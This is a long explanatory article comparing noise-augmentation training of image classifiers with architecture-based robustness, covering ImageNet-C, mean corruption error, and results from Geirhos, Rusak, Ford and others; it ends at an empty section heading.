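# Training image classifiers on noise that resembles the test noise, compared with building robustness into the architecture

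## What does it mean to match training noise to test noise, and how is robustness measured?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "goldfish" or "school bus", to a photograph. Classifiers do much worse on degraded photographs than on clear ones. ResNet-50, a standard network, mislabels 23.9% of the clear test photographs in ImageNet, a large photograph collection with 1,000 classes. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) added random grain to the same photographs, like the grain that appears in poor light. By their figures, the network mislabeled about 71% of the grainy photographs, averaged over five strengths of grain.

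Suppose a developer wants to run ResNet-50 on a camera that works at night. She can add grain to the training images so that the network learns to label grainy pictures, or she can leave the images unchanged and give the network a structure that responds less to grain.

Grain is one kind of image corruption. Corruptions are changes such as noise, blur, fog or compression that leave the content recognisable and do not target a particular model. An adversarial attack is a small change computed to make a particular model err. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as average accuracy over common corruptions, and adversarial robustness as accuracy under the worst small change an attacker can find.

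ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image and records how strongly each patch matches each filter. Each filter is a grid of numbers a few pixels wide. The next layer applies its own filters to those records, and so on, so later layers respond to larger and more complicated patterns. The last layer gives each class a score. During training, an algorithm feeds labelled images through the network and adjusts the numbers in the filters to reduce the errors. ResNet-50 has 50 layers. Kaiming He and colleagues, who introduced the design in 2015, made such a deep network trainable by adding shortcuts that carry the input of a group of layers around the group and add it to the output.

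Data augmentation enlarges a training set with randomly altered copies of its images, commonly cropped or mirrored, that keep the original labels. Noise training is data augmentation with random noise. For example, *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (Rusak, Schott and colleagues, 2020) adds noise to half of the images in every training batch and leaves the rest unchanged to protect clean accuracy, the share of undegraded test images that the network labels correctly.

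### What each kind of noise does to a pixel

Pixel values here run from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness). Five kinds of noise recur in the experiments.

| Noise | New value of a pixel whose value was x | What sets the strength |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | x plus a random draw from a bell curve centred on 0 | σ, the standard deviation of the draw |
| Uniform | x plus a random draw from −w to w, all values equally likely | the width w |
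| Salt-and-pepper (impulse) | black or white with probability p, otherwise still x | the probability p |
| Shot (Poisson) | a random count with average kx, divided by k | k: a smaller k gives more noise |
| Speckle | x plus x times a bell-curve draw | the standard deviation of the draw |

Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 leaves a mid-grey pixel of 0.5 between 0.4 and 0.6 about two times in three. Uniform noise has no rare large jumps. When drawn from between −0.35 and 0.35, it has the same standard deviation as Gaussian noise with σ of about 0.20. Both types are equally strong in dark and bright areas. Shot noise occurs because light is discrete and a sensor in effect counts photons. It grows with brightness, as does speckle noise. At a speckle strength of 0.2, a pixel of 0.9 receives noise with a standard deviation of 0.18, while a pixel of 0.1 receives only 0.02. Salt-and-pepper noise turns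 some pixels black or white and leaves the rest unchanged. Bit errors can cause it, and impulse noise is the version for colour images.

Clipping sets any noisy pixel value below 0 to 0 (black) and any value above 1 to 1 (white). In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) added uniform noise to grey, low-contrast images and found that 17.2% of pixels were clipped at a noise width of 0.6 and 44.4% at 0.9, the top strength.

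### How close is the match?

A developer who knows the test noise can train on the same kind of noise at the same strength. Geirhos and colleagues did this, drawing the training strength at random from the levels in their test. In a similar set-up, Rusak and colleagues trained on Gaussian noise with σ drawn from 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26 and 0.38, the five levels in the benchmark they tested on.

The match is looser when training and test noise are the same type but differ in strength, as when a network is trained at σ = 0.5 and tested at no more than σ = 0.38.

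Training and test noise can also be different kinds of corruption that look similar. Speckle noise looks much like Gaussian noise, and salt-and-pepper noise looks to most people like uniform noise. But similarity depends on the viewer. When Geirhos and colleagues trained a network on salt-and-pepper noise, it performed at chance level on uniform noise.

Fog is unrelated to Gaussian noise because it washes out broad areas of a picture and adds no grain. After training on Gaussian noise, improvement on either fog or a similar noise such as speckle counts as transfer. A claim that noise training works or fails is of little use unless the reader knows how close the test noise was to the training noise.

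### ImageNet-C and the mean corruption error

Most of the evidence on transfer comes from ImageNet-C, the benchmark that Hendrycks and Dietterich built by applying 15 corruptions to the ImageNet validation images. They fall into four categories:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom blur
- weather: snow, frost, fog and changes of brightness
- digital: changes of contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

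Each corruption comes at five severities, which makes 75 test conditions. The benchmark stores its images as lightly compressed JPEG files, so a picture with Gaussian noise also has slight compression damage. Adding noise at the benchmark's levels therefore doesn't reproduce its images exactly.

The simplest score is average accuracy over all 75 conditions. Hendrycks and Dietterich proposed another, the mean corruption error or mCE. Corruptions differ in difficulty, so they divide a network's errors on each corruption by those of AlexNet, an early deep network from 2012. Write $E_{s,c}$ for the share of images that a network mislabels under corruption $c$ at severity $s$. Then

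$$
\mathrm{CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}},\qquad
\mathrm{mCE}=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\mathrm{CE}_c .
$$

In an invented benchmark with two corruptions at two severities, a new network mislabels 48% and 80% of the images under noise, where AlexNet mislabels 70% and 90%. The corruption error for noise is 128/160, or 80%. Under fog, the new network mislabels 35% and 63%, against 60% and 80% for AlexNet, so the corruption error is 98/140, or 70%. The mCE is the average of the two, 75%, but the network mislabels 56.5% of the images on average, which is an accuracy of 43.5%.

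Lower scores are better, and AlexNet scores 100 by construction. In the original measurements, ResNet-50 scored 76.7 and SqueezeNet, a compact network, scored 104.4.

Dividing by AlexNet's error makes a gain on noise count for less in the mCE than in plain average accuracy. AlexNet's highest errors are on the three noise corruptions, up to 92.3% for impulse noise, and its lowest is on brightness, at 56.5%. Cutting a network's error by one percentage point therefore lowers its corruption error by about 1.8 points on brightness but only about 1.1 on impulse noise.

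A network can also lower its mCE by becoming more accurate on all images, including clean ones. To separate this from robustness, Hendrycks and Dietterich defined a relative mCE, which subtracts each network's error on clean images from its error on corrupted images before dividing. Suppose the invented network above mislabels 20% of clean images and AlexNet 40%. Noise then adds 28 and 60 percentage points to the new network's error, and 30 and 50 to AlexNet's. The ratio is 88/80, or 110%, so the new network makes fewer errors than AlexNet in total but loses more accuracy to noise. ResNet-50 shows the same pattern, with an mCE of 76.7 and a relative mCE of 105.0.

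### Percentage points and relative gains

Two further ways of stating a result cause more confusion than the mCE does. Suppose noise training lifts one network's accuracy on corrupted images from 40% to 48%. That is a gain of 8 percentage points, and a relative gain of 20%, because 8 is a fifth of 40. Suppose a V1 front-end, a first network stage that imitates the first cortical area to process visual input, lifts another network from 20% to 25%. That is 5 points, and a relative gain of 25%. Anyone who compares the relative gains will prefer the front-end. Yet out of every 100 corrupted images noise training rescued eight, and the front-end five. (Measured on errors, which fell from 80% to 75%, the front-end's relative improvement shrinks to about 6%.)

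The two research traditions tend to report gains differently. On the noise-training side, Rusak and colleagues give accuracy in per cent, so their gains can be read directly in percentage points. Work on V1 front-ends often gives relative gains. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (Piper, Oliveira and Marques, 2024) reports a relative gain of 18.1% for a small ResNet with stages that imitate the retina and V1, tested on Tiny ImageNet-C, a version of the benchmark with 200 classes and images of 64 by 64 pixels. Accuracy averaged over the 15 corruptions rises from about 22% to 26%, or about four points. *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (Barbulescu, Marques and Oliveira, 2023) reports a relative difference of 8.72% between two versions of a V1 front-end, which would be just over two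 points on a hypothetical baseline of 25% accuracy.

Converting a relative gain in accuracy to percentage points requires the baseline accuracy, because the gain in points is the relative gain multiplied by the baseline. The same gain in points looks larger in relative terms when the baseline is low.

### Why test corruptions stay out of training

Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C, and they ask researchers who do so to state it clearly. The benchmark is meant to test whether a network can handle corruptions nobody foresaw, much as people cope with a new photo filter without practice. Researchers who know the test corruptions can add them to the training set and "trivially adapt", as Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) put it in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*. The score would then overstate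 how well the network will do on a corruption outside the benchmark. Hendrycks and Dietterich permit cropping, mirroring and other distortions such as uniform noise, and they supply four extra corruptions for tuning: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation.

The rule against training on the test corruptions is a problem for noise training, because Gaussian noise is one of them. Noise makes up three of the 15 corruptions, so a method that gained 30 points on those three and nothing elsewhere would still raise average accuracy by 6 points. Rusak and colleagues put a score in brackets whenever training included a test corruption, and they give a second score over the 12 corruptions that are not noise. They also train another network on speckle noise, which the rule allows. AugMix, an augmentation method that blends several altered copies of an image, leaves out operations that change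 contrast, colour, brightness and sharpness, to keep training separate from the test. Mintun and colleagues found that such exclusions are incomplete, because augmentations that look similar to the test corruptions can still be used.

The rule is meant for a benchmark of unforeseen corruptions. It doesn't apply to the developer with the night camera, because she knows what grain her sensor produces, and training on it is ordinary engineering. But a good result on that grain gives her no reason to expect a good result in fog.

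### Architectural inductive bias

Her other option was to change the network. Many settings of a network's weights can fit the same training images equally well, so something other than the data has to favour one over another. *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues, 2018) defines an inductive bias as something that lets a learning algorithm prefer one solution to another independently of the observed data. The bias is architectural when it comes from the structure of the network. The paper also counts data augmentation as an inductive bias in the broad sense, so the word "architectural" is needed to tell the two apart.

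Convolution is the familiar example, and *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, derives it from a single requirement. Start with a layer in which every output position has its own weight for every pixel. For an image of a million pixels, that takes about 10¹² weights. Now require that shifting the image merely shifts the output by the same amount. The weights can then no longer depend on the position $(i,j)$ in the image, only on the offset $(a,b)$ from it, and the output becomes

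$$
H_{i,j}=u+\sum_{a}\sum_{b}V_{a,b}\,X_{i+a,\,j+b},
$$

where $X$ is the image, $V$ the filter and $u$ a constant. About four million weights remain. Limiting the offsets to a small neighbourhood cuts the number again, to 49 for a filter of 7 by 7 pixels. These restrictions suit photographs, Battaglia and colleagues explain, because nearby pixels vary together and the statistics of an image are much the same all over it.

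Classification also requires the label to stay the same when the object moves. *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (2021) calls this property invariance. Equivariance is its term for the earlier property, that the output shifts with the input. Pooling, which summarises neighbouring outputs in one number, adds invariance to small shifts, according to *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025). A developer could teach a network the same tolerance by training it on many shifted copies of each image, but convolution and pooling provide much of it before training begins.

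ResNet-50 has the convolutional bias and still mislabels about 71% of noisy photographs, so an architectural defence against noise has to add a different bias. A V1 front-end does this by replacing the first trainable filters with a fixed bank of Gabor filters, the striped, localised patterns that many V1 neurons respond to. Fixing the filters carries a risk because, as Battaglia and colleagues warn, a bias that does not suit the task can constrain a network too strongly and make it perform worse.

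## Does training on the test noise work, and does it carry over to other noise?

Adding the expected noise to the training images is simpler than building robustness into the architecture, and several groups tested it between 2016 and 2018. In their experiments, training on a corruption raised accuracy on that corruption. The gain carried over to some other corruptions but not to others, and in the best-known experiment it barely carried over from one kind of noise to another.

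### Early studies of blur and noise

The early studies relied on fine-tuning, which takes a network already trained on clear photographs and briefly trains it further on corrupted ones. In *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*, Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016) fine-tuned VGG-16, a 16-layer convolutional network, for three more passes through ImageNet. They used a mix of sharp images and images with four strengths of defocus blur, the kind an unfocused lens produces. Under the strongest blur, top-5 accuracy, the share of images for which the right class is among the network's five best guesses, rose from 61.0% to 87.0%. On sharp images it fell only from 90.9% to 90.6%.

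The same network also improved on blur from a shaking camera, which it had not been trained on, from 69.0% to 80.8%. On blur from straight horizontal motion, it fell slightly from 83.3% to 80.7%. Training on one kind of blur may not help with another, because defocus smears a picture equally in every direction while straight motion smears it in only one. Fine-tuning on camera shake carried over better to other blurs, reaching 82.4% on the strongest defocus blur and 88.5% on horizontal motion.

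Zhou, Song and Cheung (2017) studied milder corruption in *On Classification of Distorted Images with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. They added motion blur, defocus blur and faint Gaussian noise (σ of at most 0.016) to every image, and fine-tuned only the first three layers of AlexNet. The corruption had raised the network's error from 42.9% to 53.1%. Fine-tuning lowered it to 47.7%, reversing about half of the increase, and left the error on clean images unchanged.

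Transfer between noise and blur is a harder test, because noise adds fine detail to an image and blur removes it. In *Quality Resilient Deep Neural Networks*, Dodge and Karam (2017) fine-tuned copies of VGG-16 on Gaussian noise with σ up to 0.39, on Gaussian blur, or on both, leaving half of the training images clean each time. The scores below are for 50 ImageNet classes and approximate the average accuracy over all corruption strengths.

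| Fine-tuned on | Score on noisy images | Score on blurred images |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 52% | 28% |
| Noise | 77% | 30% |
| Blur | 49% | 67% |
| Noise and blur | 77% | 63% |

Training on noise raised the score on noise by 25 points and on blur by 2. Training on blur raised the score on blur by 39 points but lowered it on noise by 3. On three other photo collections, training on one corruption changed the score on the other by between −1 and +5 points. A network trained on both came close to the better of the two single-corruption networks on each corruption, so a developer who expects noise and blur can prepare one network for both.

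These figures compare networks before and after fine-tuning. To see how much room for improvement remained, Dodge and Karam also compared fine-tuned networks with people. In *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance* (2017), they asked 15 people online to identify ten breeds of dog in noisy or blurred photographs, with no time limit. The fine-tuned networks were well below human accuracy. *Can the early human visual system compete with Deep Neural Networks?* (2017) used easier categories, such as butterflies and elephants, and showed people each picture for only 100 milliseconds. The fine-tuned networks then came close to human accuracy, except at the strongest distortions.

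### The human baseline

Geirhos and colleagues ran a much larger comparison with people. They grouped ImageNet's classes into 16 everyday categories such as dog, car and chair, because most people who see a German shepherd call it a dog. An image appeared for 200 milliseconds, a noise pattern replaced it for another 200, and the observer then had 1.5 seconds to click on a category. The brief display and the noise pattern were meant to limit feedback between brain areas, which standard networks lack. The group collected 82,880 trials across twelve distortions, including blur, low contrast, rotation and uniform noise, with three to six observers per distortion.

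Three networks trained on ordinary photographs (ResNet-152, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet) did about as well as human observers when only the colours changed. The observers were more accurate on the other distortions, and much more accurate on uniform noise. At a noise width of 0.1, they still chose the right category 75% of the time. Under strong uniform noise, ResNet-152 labelled nearly every picture a bottle. The networks did this badly even though they had probably trained on clean versions of the test photographs, which came from ImageNet's training set.

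Dodge and Karam had objected to an earlier round of these experiments that people may have seen distorted images before, while the networks had not. The observers also completed 256 practice trials before the main trials on uniform noise, though without feedback on their answers. Geirhos and colleagues reply that their observers had never seen many of the exact distortions in the test, so human accuracy shows that good generalisation is possible. They then removed the networks' disadvantage by training them on the distortions.

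### Networks trained on the test distortion

All of the new networks had the structure of ResNet-50, with 16 outputs instead of 1,000, and trained from scratch on about a fifth of ImageNet. Geirhos and colleagues prepared nine kinds of training image:

- undistorted colour, greyscale and low contrast
- blur, and high-pass filtering, which keeps edges and fine detail and removes broad shading
- phase noise, which shifts the wave patterns that make up an image by random amounts
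- rotation
- salt-and-pepper noise and uniform noise

Each network in one set trained on a single kind of image for 100 passes through the data. Each network in another set trained for 200 passes, with uniform noise on half of the images and one other kind for the rest. Two more networks trained on eight of the nine kinds for 200 passes, one without uniform noise and the other without salt-and-pepper noise. Training and test strengths matched for all the networks.

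Each specialised network beat the human observers by a large margin on the distortion it was trained on, except for salt-and-pepper noise, where there are no human data to compare. The two networks trained on eight kinds of image also reached high accuracy on all eight, and the specialised networks only matched them or did slightly better. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that a standard architecture and standard training are enough to handle a distortion known in advance, without the more complicated structure of the human visual system. For the developer with the night camera, this is a strong argument for training on her sensor's grain before she considers redesigning the network.

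Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026) reanalysed the data from these experiments in *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry*. They also found that the specialised networks, and networks trained on mixtures of noise, were significantly more accurate than people, though the networks still made a different pattern of mistakes. Because they used the original data, their result supports the calculation but isn't an independent replication.

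The specialised networks also had much more training than the people they outperformed. Each network trained on a very large number of labelled examples of one distortion, while the observers had a few minutes of practice. Dodge and Karam's networks, which did worse than people at identifying dog breeds, were fine-tuned on only 250 photographs. The amount of training data may explain part of the difference between the two results, although the categories and viewing times also differed.

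### The same networks on other noise

Networks trained on one type of distortion did poorly on others. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise scored near chance (6.25% with 16 categories) on uniform noise, and vice versa. For other pairs of distortions, training on one slightly improved accuracy on the other in a few cases and reduced it in others, compared with a network trained on undistorted colour images.

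More variety in training made little difference. The two networks trained on eight kinds of image reached only about 11 to 14% accuracy on the noise left out of their training, where a specialist reached more than 70%. That put them 5 to 8 points above chance, compared with at least 64 for a specialist. Each had trained on a noise that looks similar to the one left out, one on salt-and-pepper noise and the other on uniform noise.

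Geirhos and colleagues inferred that training on distortions may not be enough to produce general robustness. They argue that the number of possible distortions is unlimited, so nobody can train on all of them. The experiment supports this inference for two severe kinds of noise, but several features of its design limit how far the inference extends.

### Severity, contrast and training time

The noise was severe, and more so than its width suggests. Before adding uniform noise, Geirhos and colleagues converted each image to greyscale and reduced its contrast to 30%, which squeezes all pixel values into the range from 0.35 to 0.65. The same amount of noise does more damage to a faint picture than to a vivid one. Uniform noise of width $w$ has a standard deviation of $w/\sqrt{3}$, so its equivalent on a picture with full contrast, ignoring clipping, is

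$$
\sigma_{\text{equivalent}}=\frac{w}{0.3\sqrt{3}} .
$$

A width of 0.1 then corresponds to a σ of about 0.19, close to the middle level of Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C, and a width of 0.2 to about 0.38, the top level. The networks also trained on three larger widths, 0.35, 0.6 and 0.9.

This severity makes the matched result more impressive, since a specialist coped with noise well beyond the usual benchmark. Severity alone can't explain the failure to transfer, however. Geirhos and colleagues compared the networks at an intermediate strength, where specialists still exceeded 70% accuracy, so the noisy images must have contained enough information to classify them. In later experiments, training on milder Gaussian noise did carry over to other noise.

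The noisy images also had reduced contrast, so a network could fail on them just because it had not trained on faint grey images. This cannot explain why training on one kind of noise did not carry over to the other, because the training images for both kinds were converted to greyscale and reduced to 30% contrast. It could partly explain why networks trained on blur or rotation failed on noise, since their training images kept full contrast. Even there it is probably not the whole explanation, because the network trained on low-contrast images was also near chance on both kinds of noise.

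The specialists of Geirhos and colleagues also trained without any ordinary colour photographs, unless colour was their specialty. Vasiljevic and colleagues had already shown how much leaving out clean images can reduce accuracy. When they fine-tuned VGG-16 only on images with the strongest defocus blur, its top-5 accuracy fell to 16.1% on sharp images and 28.0% on horizontal motion blur. With sharp images mixed in, it scored 91.0% and 80.6%, and it lost less than one point on the blur it had trained on. Some of the specialists' poor performance on other distortions may therefore come from the missing clean images. The networks trained on eight kinds of image are better evidence of whether training carries over to other noise, because undistorted colour was one of the eight, and they still failed on the noise left out of their training.

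The networks trained on uniform noise plus one other distortion did better than the specialists, both on their training distortions and on a few others, but they also trained for 200 passes rather than 100. A control network trained on uniform noise alone for 200 passes also improved, and Geirhos and colleagues accept that the longer training may explain most of the gain. The experiment therefore gives no good evidence that adding a second distortion improves transfer.

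For the networks trained on eight kinds of image, the extra time works in the other direction. They failed on the missing noise despite training for twice as long as the specialists, so a shortage of passes is an unlikely excuse. (Each kind of image did take up only an eighth of their training, the equivalent of about 25 full passes, but this was enough for high accuracy on all eight.)

Geirhos and colleagues tested broad training on only two distortions left out of training, and one of them, uniform noise, was among the hardest for every network. They did not train a network on everything except blur, or everything except rotation. Their result shows that training on some kinds of noise doesn't necessarily make a network robust to all kinds, but it doesn't show that broad training fails on every new corruption. The camera-shake results of Vasiljevic and colleagues are a clear case of transfer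 between related corruptions.

### Re-tests with newer networks

A network may need only a small share of noisy images in its training data, at least when the pictures are small. *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026) describes experiments on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images in ten classes, with Gaussian noise, salt-and-pepper noise and blur. Test loss, a measure of how far the network's class scores are from the correct answers, dropped sharply once 5% of the training images were corrupt and levelled off beyond about 10%.

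Very small training sets give less dependable results. Dai and Berleant (2021), in *Benchmarking Robustness of Deep Learning Classifiers Using Two-Factor Perturbation*, fine-tuned networks on sets of 500 CIFAR-10 images with noise, rotation or both, and tested them on 69 versions of the test images. AlexNet's average accuracy rose, but ResNet-50's fell.

The best noise to train on may also depend on the network. *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance* (2026) compares ResNets with a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and processes each patch using information from all the others. The ResNets gained most from training with impulse noise, and the transformer from Gaussian noise. The conclusions of the 2018 experiments, which used only ResNet-50, may therefore not hold in full for transformers.

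*A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (Gao, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to re-testing the 2018 result on a transformer. Despite the title, the training images contained ordinary corruptions and no adversarial attacks. Gao, Agarwal and colleagues took ViT-B/16, a transformer already trained on ImageNet, and fine-tuned it on 10,000 images with either Gaussian noise or Gaussian blur. The strongest blur training raised accuracy on new blurred images from 64.9% to 75.3%, and noise training also improved accuracy on new noisy images. Each kind of training had little or no effect on accuracy for the other corruption, and accuracy on clean images hardly changed.

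This agrees with what Dodge and Karam found for VGG-16 nine years earlier. With only 1,000 test images, each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about three points, so a small amount of transfer could have gone undetected. Noise and blur are also very different kinds of corruption. Gao and colleagues did not test whether training on one kind of noise helps with another, and they leave transfer between similar corruptions to future work.

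## How strong should the training noise be, and can one kind of noise protect against many?

Rusak and colleagues had far more success in 2020, when they trained ResNet-50 with Gaussian noise as the only corruption. The model became more accurate on blur, frost and JPEG compression as well as on noise. They credit careful tuning of the noise and keeping clean images in the training data.

### The recipe

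They started from a ResNet-50 already trained on clean ImageNet photographs. Because half of each batch stayed clean, the training algorithm on average reduces

$$
\tfrac12\,L\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\tfrac12\,L\big(f_\theta(\mathrm{clip}(x+\delta)),y\big),\qquad \delta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I),
$$

where $x$ is an image, $y$ its label, $\delta$ the noise and $f_\theta$ the network with weights $\theta$. The loss $L$ is large when the network gives the right class a low probability. Fine-tuning took 30 to 90 passes through the data, with the small step size at which the original training had ended and later a tenth of that. Training from random weights for 120 passes gave worse results.

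Rusak and colleagues tuned the noise level, σ, by trying nine values, both singly and in sets from which they drew a value for each image. The best single value was about 0.5, higher than the strongest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C (0.38). The table gives accuracies, in per cent, for a network trained at that level and one trained at the benchmark's five levels.

| Training | Clean images | All 15 corruptions | 3 noise corruptions | 12 other corruptions |
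|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 76.1 | 39.2 | 26.8 | 42.3 |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 75.9 | 49.4 | 58.6 | 47.1 |
| Gaussian noise, the benchmark's five levels | 76.1 | 49.2 | 65.2 | 45.2 |

The noise column can be calculated from the columns next to it. If all 15 corruptions have equal weight, accuracy on the three noise corruptions is 15 times the overall accuracy minus 12 times the accuracy on the other corruptions, all divided by three. The paper's separate results for each noise corruption average 27%, 58% and 65%, which are within a point of the calculated values.

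### What exact matching gains and loses

The two noise-trained networks are tied on overall accuracy because two differences cancel out. Matching the noise levels exactly raises accuracy by almost 7 points on the three noise corruptions but lowers it by about 2 points on each of the other 12.

The network trained at σ = 0.5 is ahead on nine of those 12, with leads of five points each on frosted-glass blur, zoom blur and pixelation. It is level on brightness and slightly behind on fog and contrast. It gained 11 points over the original ResNet-50 on frosted glass (27% to 38%), 10 on pixelation and 9 on JPEG compression. It gained nothing on brightness or contrast and lost two points on fog.

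This doesn't prove that matching itself harms transfer, because the matched noise was also weaker, with an average σ of 0.20, and more varied. Rusak and colleagues report that once they had found a good single value of σ, drawing it from a set was unnecessary, and even harmful on corruptions other than noise.

They also chose σ = 0.5 because it gave the best accuracy on ImageNet-C itself. A developer who can't see the test corruptions might choose a worse value, so 47.1% is somewhat optimistic. The best σ was again about 0.5 on MNIST-C, a benchmark of corrupted handwritten digits, where noise training raised accuracy from 86.9% to 92.4%. Other researchers used much weaker noise on small colour photographs, as described below, so 0.5 is not a universal setting.

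The network trained on speckle noise is a cleaner test of transfer, because speckle is not among the 15 corruptions. It reached 46.4% overall after only ten passes. Its accuracy rose from 29% to 55% on Gaussian noise, from 24% to 49% on impulse noise, and by about two points on the 12 non-noise corruptions. Training on one kind of noise can therefore protect against other kinds at the benchmark's strengths. Geirhos and colleagues had not found this with their more severe noise.

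### Training on the noise that hurts most

Rusak and colleagues looked for a way of disturbing each pixel at random that is more damaging than Gaussian noise, and trained the classifier on that. They call this method adversarial noise training. A second, small network called the generator produces random noise independently of the image, and only the statistics of the noise adapt to the classifier. An ordinary adversarial attack instead computes a separate change for each image.

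The generator takes Gaussian noise as input and passes it through four layers of filters. In the basic version, each filter covers a single pixel (1x1), so the noise at one pixel can't depend on the noise at its neighbours. Its distribution can still take many shapes besides a bell curve. The standard generator has only 983 trainable parameters.

The generator could do unlimited damage by making the noise ever stronger. To prevent this, Rusak and colleagues rescale each noise pattern to a fixed size ε, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. They set ε to 135, the average size of Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 after clipping. Spread over the 150,528 numbers in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, that is a typical change of 0.35. (It is less than 0.5 because clipping cuts off the largest jumps.)

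Training then alternates between two steps. The algorithm adjusts the generator to raise the classifier's loss, and then adjusts the classifier to lower it:

$$
\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\phi}\;\mathbb E\big[L\big(f_\theta(\mathrm{clip}(x+\delta)),y\big)\big],\qquad \delta=g_\phi(z),\quad \lVert\delta\rVert_2=\varepsilon,
$$

where $g_\phi$ is the generator and $z$ its Gaussian input. Half of each batch stays clean. The current generator supplies noise for 30% of the images and saved earlier versions for the remaining 20%. This replay keeps the classifier from forgetting noise it has already learned to handle. Three times per pass through the data, a fresh generator replaces the old one, in case the old one has got stuck on a pattern that is no longer very harmful.

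The generator's noise was more damaging than Gaussian noise. It made the original ResNet-50 misclassify a typical image at a size of 16, whereas Gaussian noise had to reach 39. After adversarial noise training, noise from a newly trained generator had to reach 95 to have the same effect, compared with 32 for the network trained on Gaussian noise at σ = 0.5.

In a second version, one layer of the generator uses 3x3-pixel filters. Neighbouring pixels can then change together, producing small clumps that look a little like snowflakes. Because this gives the generator more ways to do damage, Rusak and colleagues reduced ε to 70.

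They also combined both versions with stylised images, which are photographs repainted in the style of another picture so that a network relies less on texture. The table gives accuracies in per cent. For comparison, it includes AugMix, which blends altered copies of an image.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Clean images | All 15 corruptions | 12 corruptions other than noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 75.9 | 49.4 | 47.1 |
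| Adversarial noise, 1x1 | 76.0 | 51.1 | 47.7 |
| Adversarial noise, 3x3 | 76.1 | 50.4 | 47.0 |
| Stylised images | 74.6 | 45.2 | 46.6 |
| Adversarial noise, 1x1, and stylised images | 74.9 | 52.2 | 49.2 |
| Adversarial noise, 3x3, and stylised images | 74.1 | 52.6 | 50.6 |
| AugMix | 77.5 | 48.3 | 50.4 |

Outside the noise category, the generator improves on plain Gaussian noise by at most 0.6 points. The 3x3 version is more accurate on snow (39% against 35% for Gaussian noise) but loses as much elsewhere. Replay matters more than filter shape. Without it, the 1x1 version dropped from 51.1% to 48.9% overall.

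Stylised images contribute more than the generator does. Rusak and colleagues also combined them with ordinary Gaussian noise at σ = 0.5, and accuracy averaged about 51.7% across all corruptions and 50.5% with the noise corruptions excluded. That is less than a percentage point below the best combination in the table, and it needs no generator. AugMix does as well on the non-noise corruptions, with higher clean accuracy and no noise training.

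The size of the benefit also depends on the network. The 1x1 version improved ResNet-50 by 5.4 points outside the noise category, but improved DenseNet-121, a convolutional network with more connections between its layers, by only 2.8.

### Noise on every image

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) had tried a similar idea a year earlier, with less success, in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. They trained InceptionV3, another convolutional network, from scratch, adding Gaussian noise to every image with σ drawn from between 0 and 0.4. Average accuracy on the ImageNet-C files rose only from 38.8% to 42.7%, and clean accuracy fell from 75.9% to 74.2%.

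Part of the shortfall came from the light JPEG compression of the benchmark files. When Ford and colleagues applied the corruptions in memory, without saving the images, accuracy rose from 45.0% to 52.6% on the 11 corruptions they averaged. On Gaussian noise, training with noise raised accuracy from 40.3% to 67.5% in memory, but only from 36.6% to 40.3% on the files. At the top severity, the noise-trained network labelled 57% of the images correctly before compression and 10% after it, though people can hardly see the difference. The network had learned to handle such a specific form of noise that slight compression undid most of the gain.

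Rusak and colleagues repeated the experiment on InceptionV3 with their own training recipe at σ = 0.4, and tested on the compressed files. Accuracy on the three noise corruptions rose by almost 20 points, compared with fewer than 4 for Ford and colleagues. On the other 12 corruptions, the gains were similar, at 4.9 points for Rusak and colleagues and 4.0 for Ford and colleagues. The two groups' results on transfer to other corruptions therefore differ much less than their overall scores suggest. Their recipes differ in the starting weights, the share of clean images and how σ was chosen, and neither group tested which of these differences preserved the gain on noise when the images were compressed.

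A later experiment explains one danger of adding noise to every training image. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a fixed σ of 0.05. Each CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers. With so many independent draws, the total size of the noise is almost always close to $\sigma\sqrt{3072}$, or about 2.8. The training images therefore lie in a thin shell around each clean image, and none lie at the clean image itself.

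When Kireev and colleagues varied the strength of the test noise, the network's loss was lowest just below σ = 0.05 and rose as the noise got stronger or weakened towards clean images. The network had fitted the strength of the noise as well as its type, which the researchers call σ-overfitting.

Keeping half of each batch clean largely eliminated σ-overfitting. A network trained that way at σ = 0.1 reached 85.0% on corrupted images and 93.2% on clean ones, compared with 80.5% and 92.5% for the network with noise on every image, and 74.6% and 95.1% for one trained without noise. The two noise-trained networks also differed in σ, so the clean images may not account for all of the 4.5-point gain on corrupted images. Overfitting to σ does not explain the results of Ford and colleagues very well, since they drew σ from 0 upwards and so included many nearly clean images.

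### Noise in patches

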